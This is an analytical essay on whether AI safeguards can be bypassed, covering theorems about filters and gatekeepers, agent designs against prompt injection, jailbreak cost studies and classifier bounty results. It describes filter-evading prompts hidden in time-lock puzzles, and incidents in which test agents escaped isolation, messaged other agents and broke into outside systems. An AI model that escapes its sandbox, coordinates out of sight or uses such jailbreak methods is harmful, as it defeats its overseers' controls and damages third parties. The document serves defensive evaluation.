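Pérez-Acle shows how much computation the gatekeeper needs to always be right. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can get every verdict right by running each program for *T* steps in a sandbox. A much faster gatekeeper can't always be right, because someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and, if the verdict arrives with enough steps left, does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers at eight values of *T*. The gatekeeper that ran each program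 for the full *T* steps was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. Since a machine with *m* bits of memory can be in 2*ᵐ* states, a check that is always right can take longer than anyone could wait.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and measured how often a short test run missed a violation that came later. Of these programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2 per cent, one of 16 steps passed 2.9 per cent, and one of 32 steps passed 0.2 per cent. Across programs of all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

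These counts leave out the programs whose status Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't settle, which probably include the hardest cases. But in a separate run of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, methods that never give a wrong verdict certified 98.2 per cent for safety, so few of the short programs can have been hard cases. A buyer can learn little about attackers from a random sample, but it suggests that the theorems have little bearing on how often a control will fail in ordinary use.

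### Filters that are weaker than the model

Input classifiers are usually much smaller and faster than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this can make some harmful prompts undetectable. They make three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers may send the model test prompts, but the filter can't use the model's internals.
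- The filter must accept nearly all prompts from some source of innocent ones, and that source is varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, however many processors they use. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that they are secure.

Under these assumptions, for some model there is a way to write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The attacker seals a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle. The sealed request looks random, so the attacker can use it to make the many arbitrary word choices involved in writing an ordinary prompt. The result reads like an innocent prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't have time to open it.

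Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists and construct one that looks for these puzzles and solves them. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, a thief exploited a flaw once considered a theoretical curiosity to take more than $60 million from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum network. The warning is fair, particularly for a company that buys a model from a developer it doesn't trust. The theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a fast filter must fail on a given model. The puzzles don't help an attacker against an ordinary model that ignores them.

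Their broader conclusion, that no filter outside the model can make it safe, is therefore stronger than the theorem supports. But a milder form of the problem does exist, since some jailbreaks in Vassilev's survey depend on text that a model can interpret but a simple filter can't.

One remedy is to use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that one might as well use it in place of the model. A company could still use a second model to check the first if it thought the two were unlikely to share the same weaknesses. But if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even filters that take much longer to run than the model fail.

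Ball and colleagues prove a related result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They construct a model and a standard of harm such that whether an answer is harmful depends on something no efficient filter can detect. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. It is easy to spot a planted secret, for example, but it would be hard to judge whether a business plan has subtly discriminatory effects.

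Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt before passing it on. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such filter can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe, all at once. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if that score is below a threshold τ. If the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps, some safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to a prompt *z* that scores exactly τ. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must leave *z* unchanged too. The result then scores τ, so it isn't safe.

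This failure is mild, since *z* is only a borderline case. To show that some prompts stay above the threshold, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near *z*. A larger limitation is that a filter which blocks prompts isn't continuous, because it can pass one prompt and reject a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, ordinary classifiers, output filters, human review and trained refusals from the theorem, so it covers very few of the controls that companies use. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe a real product.

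### What it costs never to admit harm

None of these theorems rules out a control that lets no harm through, if the control may refuse some harmless cases. Pérez-Acle gives the condition for such a gatekeeper. Let *P* be the set of permitted programs, *O* the programs the gatekeeper must admit, and *A* those it does admit. It admits everything it must and nothing forbidden if *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between *O* and *P*. If a company only needs its assistant to run ten standard reports, *A* can be a list of those ten programs, even though no algorithm can identify every safe program.

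Admitting only the programs in *A* means rejecting every safe program outside it, and there can be many. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model program with three, four or five states under a crude rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe program, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. Under a similar rule against leaking secrets, which admits only programs that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Programs this small can be classified exactly, so these losses come from the crudeness of the rules. The Linux kernel also rejects some safe extension programs, because it admits only those it can prove safe.

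For larger programs and open-ended text, some loss is unavoidable, but it can be small in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any pattern of ordinary use, there is a sound guard that blocks permitted outputs arbitrarily rarely. The guard relies on a finite list that covers nearly all ordinary outputs. It passes the permitted outputs on that list and blocks everything else. No general method can construct such guards for an undecidable policy, so the result doesn't provide a way to build a product. But it does show that a guard with infinitely many possible false refusals may make very few in a year of use.

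For guards that aren't sound, Amer and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss from attacks. If an adversary accounts for a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the guard's average error in ordinary use.

False refusals can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a guard may withhold a warning, a remedy, or the argument that would have exposed a mistake in the policy. A guard might block a report because it describes an attack, even though a security team needs it. Someone who sets a control to block uncertain cases still has to find out what it blocks.

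Moving the control can sometimes avoid the trade. No algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether it will perform a forbidden action, but a monitor that checks each action before it happens, and can stop it, enforces the ban exactly. It needs only a list of forbidden actions and complete coverage. The office assistant's mail server enforces the ban on outside addresses this way. But if a permitted message could have harmful content, the monitor has to judge that content, and the original difficulty returns.

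The theorems therefore refute any product claim that a detector stops everything harmful and nothing harmless in open-ended text or code, where harm depends on meaning or effect. They don't refute a claim that a detector stops every harmful case but also refuses some harmless ones, or that it blocks a precisely specified action, although either claim may be false for other reasons. Amer and colleagues advise against requiring that a system never produce some output defined by its meaning. They recommend that the requirement instead state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the adversary it assumes.

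## Controls that do not have to recognise an attack

The record of broken defences and the mathematical limits mainly concern controls that depend on working out what a text means or what a program will do. Restrictions don't depend on this, which is the best objection to the claim that every layer can be bypassed.

The office assistant's mail permission is one such control. The mail server checks only the address, so the stranger gains nothing by wording his email cleverly. Even if he controlled the model completely, the server would still block any message to him. The company therefore doesn't need to estimate how easily someone could fool the model.

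*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends putting controls at the point where an agent's decisions turn into actions. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Restrictions would still be useful even if the conjecture is wrong and some models turn out to be very hard to fool.

### Designs that keep strangers' text away from decisions

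The mail permission blocks customers along with attackers, and it still lets the stranger have a fraudulent message sent to a colleague. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build more selective restrictions into an agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

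| Pattern | What the design restricts | What hostile text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from ready-made actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
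| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, which then runs on the untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the request that the model made before the deletion |

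Suppose an employee asks a dual-model assistant to send her manager a summary of this week's project emails. The planning model has the reading model summarise the emails and store the result under a name, such as SUMMARY. It then issues an instruction to send SUMMARY to the manager without seeing the text, which ordinary software fills in just before sending. If an attacker wrote one of the emails and included a request for the salary list, that request reaches only the reading model, which can't send anything. The attacker can still make the summary false. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis of a similar email and calendar assistant. They also warn that if the user is replying to the attacker, a plan-then-execute assistant might look up more sensitive information and include it in the reply.

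CaMeL, three of whose developers also co-wrote the design patterns paper, is meant to close this gap. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a privileged model that sees only trusted instructions, a quarantined model that handles untrusted data, and a custom interpreter that runs the privileged model's code and enforces policies. The policies use *information-flow control*, in which each piece of data carries a label recording where it came from and who may see it, and anything computed from the data inherits the label. A summary of the salary list is therefore as confidential as the list. Before each sensitive action, ordinary software compares the labels with the policy.

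Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested a similar Microsoft design, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks and hides hostile instructions in the material they read. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, both running on GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

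| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack counted in the results for both agents, so FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks is that it is more useful. The benchmark scored three attacks on FIDES as successes even with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection because the policy permitted the action or the attack had no real effect. They also labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right but couldn't have revealed a missing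 label. A company, however, has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a successor that comes with a proof. It is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and the team used it to build an agent called Randori. They ran AgentDojo's banking tasks under attack 1,296 times, using three models, and Randori resisted all but two attacks. However, two-thirds of the task and attack combinations were easy to resist, because the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never include. The other third accounted for 423 runs and both failures. When the team reran CaMeL, its policy checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, though many didn't finish. With the checks off, 3 of the 141 harder attacks succeeded on one model.

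Rewording an email doesn't change its label, which gives us a separate reason to expect a near-zero attack success rate from these designs. Such a rate therefore means more for them than for a detector.

### The price in lost function

In the Microsoft test, the basic agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the four sets without policy checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent with checks, recovering about a fifth of the loss. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, its advantage over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

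Better models can't remove the whole loss, because in some tasks the agent's actions have to depend on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the agent can't plan its actions before it reads the list. Costa and colleagues found that about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks were of this kind, but only 5 per cent of the office tasks. FIDES can handle some of them by asking the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attack, although it can be wrong. Restrictions on agents therefore have the same limit as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, which can't admit every safe program without also admitting unsafe ones.

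The loss was similar in other designs. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policy checks, it completed 18 of 48 banking runs on each of two models, about half its usual rate. They also cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Randori's checks are always on, yet it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with checks. This is partly because Randori allows *endorsement*, an explicit step in which the agent's program marks a piece of untrusted data as trustworthy.

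Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack, but it can't pay a genuine bill from a file either. A rule based only on where text came from can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one if both arrive by the same route. CaMeL's developers encountered the same kind of attack in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model.

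### A fixed rule on the output

A simpler approach leaves the agent unchanged and checks its output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reported the best-known result for this approach in April 2026, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The paper is by Priyal Deep and six co-authors, most of them at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

Deep and her co-authors put three secrets, including an access token, into the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round, learned from the replies, and continued for up to 500 rounds. The researchers tested five defences one at a time, and the chatbot leaked secrets under each of them, between rounds 39 and 277. An output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions. The chatbot leaked nothing in three runs of 500 rounds each,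 either with the filter alone or with the filter and all the other defences combined.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers measured leaks in almost the same way as the filter detects them. Their scoring program searched each reply for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name, and any run of seven or more words from the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that both methods miss paraphrases and encoded text, so a secret disclosed in either form would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The result of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter worked as written, but not whether the attacker learned anything. The total number of attacks is also unclear, since six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

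When the researchers removed only the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any of these leaks to include a complete secret. So the experiment produced no example of the filter blocking a complete secret that the other defences had let through.

Such a filter can guarantee that no reply contains a particular string of characters. If the aim is to stop anyone from learning the secret, however, the filter is a detector and can be bypassed in the same way as a list of banned phrases. The paper also recommends keeping secrets out of the model's instructions and having separate software perform the operations that need them. This restriction protects against disclosure in any form, because the model can't reveal a secret it never received.

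### What a guarantee depends on

Guarantees for restrictions all have the form "property *P* holds if assumptions *A*₁ to *Aₙ* hold". For the mail permission, *P* might be that nothing the assistant sends reaches anyone outside the company. At least four assumptions are necessary:

- *A*₁: the assistant can send information out only through the mail server;
- *A*₂: every address on the list delivers only to colleagues;
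- *A*₃: the assistant can't change the list, and neither can anyone it might persuade;
- *A*₄: the server applies the check correctly to every message.

If all four assumptions are true, *P* holds whatever the stranger writes. So if the salary list reaches him through the assistant, at least one assumption is false. A sensible attacker will therefore look for a false assumption rather than try to outwit the check. For example, *A*₂ is false if an internal mailing list includes an outside contractor. *A*₁ may be true when the company installs the assistant but become false a month later, when somebody lets it open web pages.

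The chance that *P* fails is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption is false. If the company gives each of the four a 2 per cent chance of being false, the chance that *P* fails is at most 8 per cent. That figure depends entirely on how well the company knows its own systems, and the proof does not help to estimate it.

The classic example from cryptography is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by adding a random digit to each message digit and dropping any carry, so that *c* = *m* + *k* (mod 10). If the key digit *k* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, every message digit *m* is equally compatible with the encrypted digit *c*. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the encrypted text except its length. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, assuming that the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused.

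During the Second World War, the Soviet office that printed the one-time pads duplicated some of the pages. When two messages use the same key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other gives *c*₁ − *c*₂ = *m*₁ − *m*₂. The key cancels out, and the difference between the two messages still contains patterns that a codebreaker can use. In the Venona project, American codebreakers worked from these duplicates for decades and read parts of nearly 3,000 messages. Shannon's theorem still held, because it assumes that keys are never reused. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, said in his Turing Award lecture that cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated.

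Shannon's proof covers only the pad's secrecy. Someone who intercepts a message can still change an encrypted digit, which changes the corresponding digit of the decrypted message, and the recipient may not notice.

Agent designs have similar weak points. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, both in places its labels don't cover. CaMeL marks a value as secret if the program changes it because of secret information, but not if the program leaves it unchanged for that reason, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. The second leak is in ordinary code outside the interpreter, which can detect whether a policy blocked an attempt and recover the secret over many attempts.

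LLMbda has a computer-checked proof that rules out the first kind of leak. The proof establishes *noninterference*, which means that data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't affect the probabilities of what the observer does see, except possibly through whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while running. Garby and colleagues call the guarantee "unconditional" for plans without endorsement, but in the same sentence they require the developer to label data sources correctly and keep a check on every sensitive action. A company would have to verify that both conditions hold. Designs with a separate policy for each tool require even more verification, because their guarantees depend on each policy being correct and complete (*SPA*, 2026).

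Some designs that are presented as secure still depend on a detector. *Twin Agent* (2026) keeps untrusted text away from the component that acts, giving it only a short hint derived from that text, and a detector screens each hint for injected instructions. The paper calls this secure by design against prompt injection, but states that the security depends on a key assumption that short injections rarely succeed against the best models and rarely get past the detector. That may be true, and short hints surely leave an attacker less room. But adaptive attackers have repeatedly refuted empirical claims of this kind, so a buyer should judge the design as a detector with a narrow input.

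### Test environments that were not isolated

Two incidents in 2026 showed that even a seemingly simple restriction like isolation can depend on assumptions nobody has checked. In both, AI companies were testing their models' hacking abilities, with some of the usual safeguards off, in environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's test machines could reach an internal service from which the models installed software packages. The service had its own internet connection to download them. Agents found flaws in the service that let them use its connection for other purposes, and they also used the service to exchange messages with agents that were supposed to be working separately. In July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

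Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and agents had regained internet access by 8 July. An alert led to the discovery of the wider activity on 19 July.

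In the second, more mundane case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran some of the tests. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

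Neither incident involved using wording to get around a network rule, so the objection that wording can't defeat a restriction still holds. Anthropic's test machines had an open connection, so the models had no isolation to bypass, and the incident mostly reflects how the companies set up and checked their tests. OpenAI's agents, however, did bypass a control by reaching the internet through a route that the control had left open for another purpose. The safety of an exception to a restriction therefore depends on the security of the software it gives access to.

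The two problems also have different remedies. Someone could have found Anthropic's problem in minutes by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment, and Anthropic says checking all the access paths beforehand would have helped. OpenAI's problem involved flaws that its staff would have had to find first, and models are getting better at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that sandboxing could become less reliable as models get better at escaping, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*.

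### Harms that no restriction covers

Restrictions limit who may use a system, what it may do, and where its output may go. They don't stop harms that involve only permitted people, actions and destinations. For example, when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions to a user who asked for them, the text goes to its intended recipient. Preventing this requires a detector that judges the content. A developer could instead deny the user access or limit the chatbot to prewritten replies, but either measure would remove most of its usefulness to the user.

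The same gap exists in agents that handle other people's text. Costa and colleagues describe attacks that alter what an agent writes without changing its actions or revealing anything confidential, and the FIDES policies allow these attacks. For example, instructions in an email might make the agent produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require that everything in an outgoing message come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of a customer's email, which is a large part of its job.

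Allowing only internal recipients doesn't help with this kind of harm, since a colleague can be deceived too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the user review each consequential action, but the user then has to recognise the attack, and a tired user may approve something unsafe.

### When "cannot be bypassed" is a legitimate claim

For some controls, then, even the existence claim is false. If the property is precise and the assumptions are true, no attack on that property exists. A vendor may then say, for example, "No text that the assistant reads can cause a payment to an account outside the approved list, provided that the payment service is its only means of paying and that only the finance department can edit the list." A buyer can check both conditions and put the sentence in a contract. By contrast, "Our agent is immune to prompt injection" does not specify a property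 that anyone could verify, and it seems to cover false summaries and forged bills, which none of the designs above prevents.

The assumptions also need checking on the system as installed, and again whenever somebody adds a tool, an address or an exception. An administrator can check some of them definitively by reading the approved list, seeing who has permission to edit it, and trying to open a connection that should be closed. For others, such as the assumption that a package service has no exploitable flaw, a search can show only that nothing has been found so far. A guarantee that rests on such an assumption means only that nobody has yet found a bypass, and how much assurance it gives depends on who looked and how hard.

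## Bypass as a question of cost

If the value of an assurance depends on who looked for a bypass and how hard they looked, it is more useful for a buyer to ask who could bypass a control, how much money and effort they would need, and how long the control would delay them. The buyer won't learn much from asking only whether it can be bypassed.

The safe industry has worked this way for decades. UL, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if testers who know how it is built can't get through the door or front within 30 minutes, using hand tools, drills, power saws and similar equipment. The clock runs only while they are working on the safe. TL-15 means 15 minutes with a shorter list of tools, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. Each rating is a lower bound on how long the safe will resist, not a guarantee that it can't be opened. The testers stop when the time is up, so a TL-30 safe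 might last another minute or another three hours. The rating also applies only to the listed tools and the tested surfaces, which for a plain TL-30 don't include the back of the safe. A 30-minute delay is useful only if an alarm brings somebody within that time.

A similar statement about the office assistant's input classifier might be: "Two experienced testers with a copy of the classifier and $5,000 of computing time worked for 40 hours without finding a malicious email that passes." A company can compare that effort with what an attacker stands to gain. An attack that costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p* pays only when *pV* > *C*, where *V* is what success is worth to the attacker. If the salary list is worth $2,000 to the stranger and he has an even chance of getting it, he should spend at most $1,000. A control that costs $5,000 to bypass is therefore good enough against him,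 but not against a competitor who would pay $50,000 for the list. Vassilev's aim of making exploits cost more than attackers can spend relies on the same comparison. It works less well for attackers who don't care about money, such as terrorists, although they can still run out of time or skill.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured resistance in roughly this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the older system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for the newer system. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so recording only whether each system broke would have shown no improvement.

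The factor of 40 comes from only two systems, and it partly reflects how much other attackers had already done. On the older system, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, whereas the newer one required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request, and basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into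 them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, provides a rougher figure for ordinary consumer products. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO investigators covertly tested the four most widely used chatbots as of April 2026, two in each of two attack scenarios. All four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours. This isn't comparable with AISI's 7 hours, because getting one plan is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. But it suggests that a determined person could get a dangerous answer from any of these products in a day or so.

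### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI, the research group that failed to break two models, gives the cost of a bypass in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker assembled another 500. All 1,500 were tried on each model, with harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber).

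To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one domain. The table gives the results for the four newest models, with the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search in the last column. The lower bound comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

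| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

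The prices for Grok and Gemini probably overstate what a skilled attacker would pay. The expert's combinations worked 77 per cent of the time on Grok, about 12 times the rate for random ones, and the expert did about 26 times better than random on Gemini. An expert would therefore need far fewer attempts, although his time also costs money. The automated scoring also missed about 24 per cent of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, and Timm and colleagues wouldn't have counted it as universal. But all these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and anyone else would have to build or find an equivalent.

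A single price per model also hides differences between domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results don't support this, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak for the cyber domain cost $24. A company that mainly worries about one kind of misuse needs the price for that kind.

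Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, and an attacker who gets a wrong answer has wasted the effort. But Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this loss of competence disappeared as models became more capable. AISI also found that its own jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so it would be unwise to rely on a jailbroken model being incompetent.

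### What "more than $14,000" means

The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical estimate based on a search that found no universal jailbreaks. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose a share *q* of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks for a certain model. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once *q* exceeds about 0.3 per cent. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most one combination in about 330 works. Someone searching at random would then need at least about 330 attempts on average, and multiplying this by the cost of an attempt gives a minimum price. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for combinations that largely duplicate each other.

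This kind of search could cost much more than $14,000, and if none of the 100 million combinations works, it would fail at any price. But a different kind of search could be much cheaper. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which can be the most effective against well-defended models. The estimate is therefore a lower bound only for random trials of one set of mostly public techniques, just as a TL-30 rating is a lower bound only for one list of tools.

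Small differences between these costs also don't reliably indicate differences in security. Part of the cost of a search is presumably the developer's charge for using the model, so a price rise could make a model look harder to break even if its safeguards hadn't changed. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is too large for pricing to explain, and the counts in the table, which don't depend on price, show the same pattern.

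Some evidence suggests that other methods do break GPT-5.6 Sol. A Russian-language post, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks that let the model find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. This second-hand account deserves limited weight, but it fits AISI's record of breaking every system it tests. It is also compatible with FAR.AI's result, since AISI doesn't limit itself to FAR.AI's list of techniques.

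FAR.AI has turned its list into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets useful answers about mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. Failing it is more informative, because it means people can break the model with techniques other developers already defend against. The standard is therefore a reasonable way to rule products out, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

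The variation between models also matters to anyone trying to prevent misuse across society. An attacker who only needs a capable model can choose whichever one costs least to break among those good enough for his purpose. If Grok 4.5 is good enough and costs less to break than Claude, making Claude ten times harder to break doesn't raise his costs. A company that deploys a chatbot wants to keep people from misusing its own product, so it is concerned with the cost of breaking that product.

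### Two versions of one defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the best public record of how much harder a developer can make a bypass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and permitted kinds of content, then used it to generate many training examples. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, so both layers are detectors.

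*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of an early version, in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four of them got answers to all eight target questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

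That system added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved it. A classifier now reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The system also works in two stages. A lightweight detector reads the model's internal calculations in every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a classifier that needs more computation. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two detectors were more independent of each other than those of a pair of ordinary classifiers.

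They had people attack four versions of the system. In the table below, a serious break is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got them for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
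| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the cheap internal detector | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. It refused one request in 2,000, and some of those requests were presumably harmful, so false refusals must be rarer still. This loss of usefulness is small compared with that in the tests of agent restrictions, where policy checks could halve the number of completed tasks. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because they only have to recognise a narrow range of dangerous subjects that most users never bring up.

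The evidence that the final version is harder to break than the others is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the oldest version, testers would have found about 3.7 serious breaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and a standard model of rare events gives about a 12 per cent chance that they would have found one or none. These figures also all come from the developer. The table shows no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version only because it is limited to Anthropic's bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

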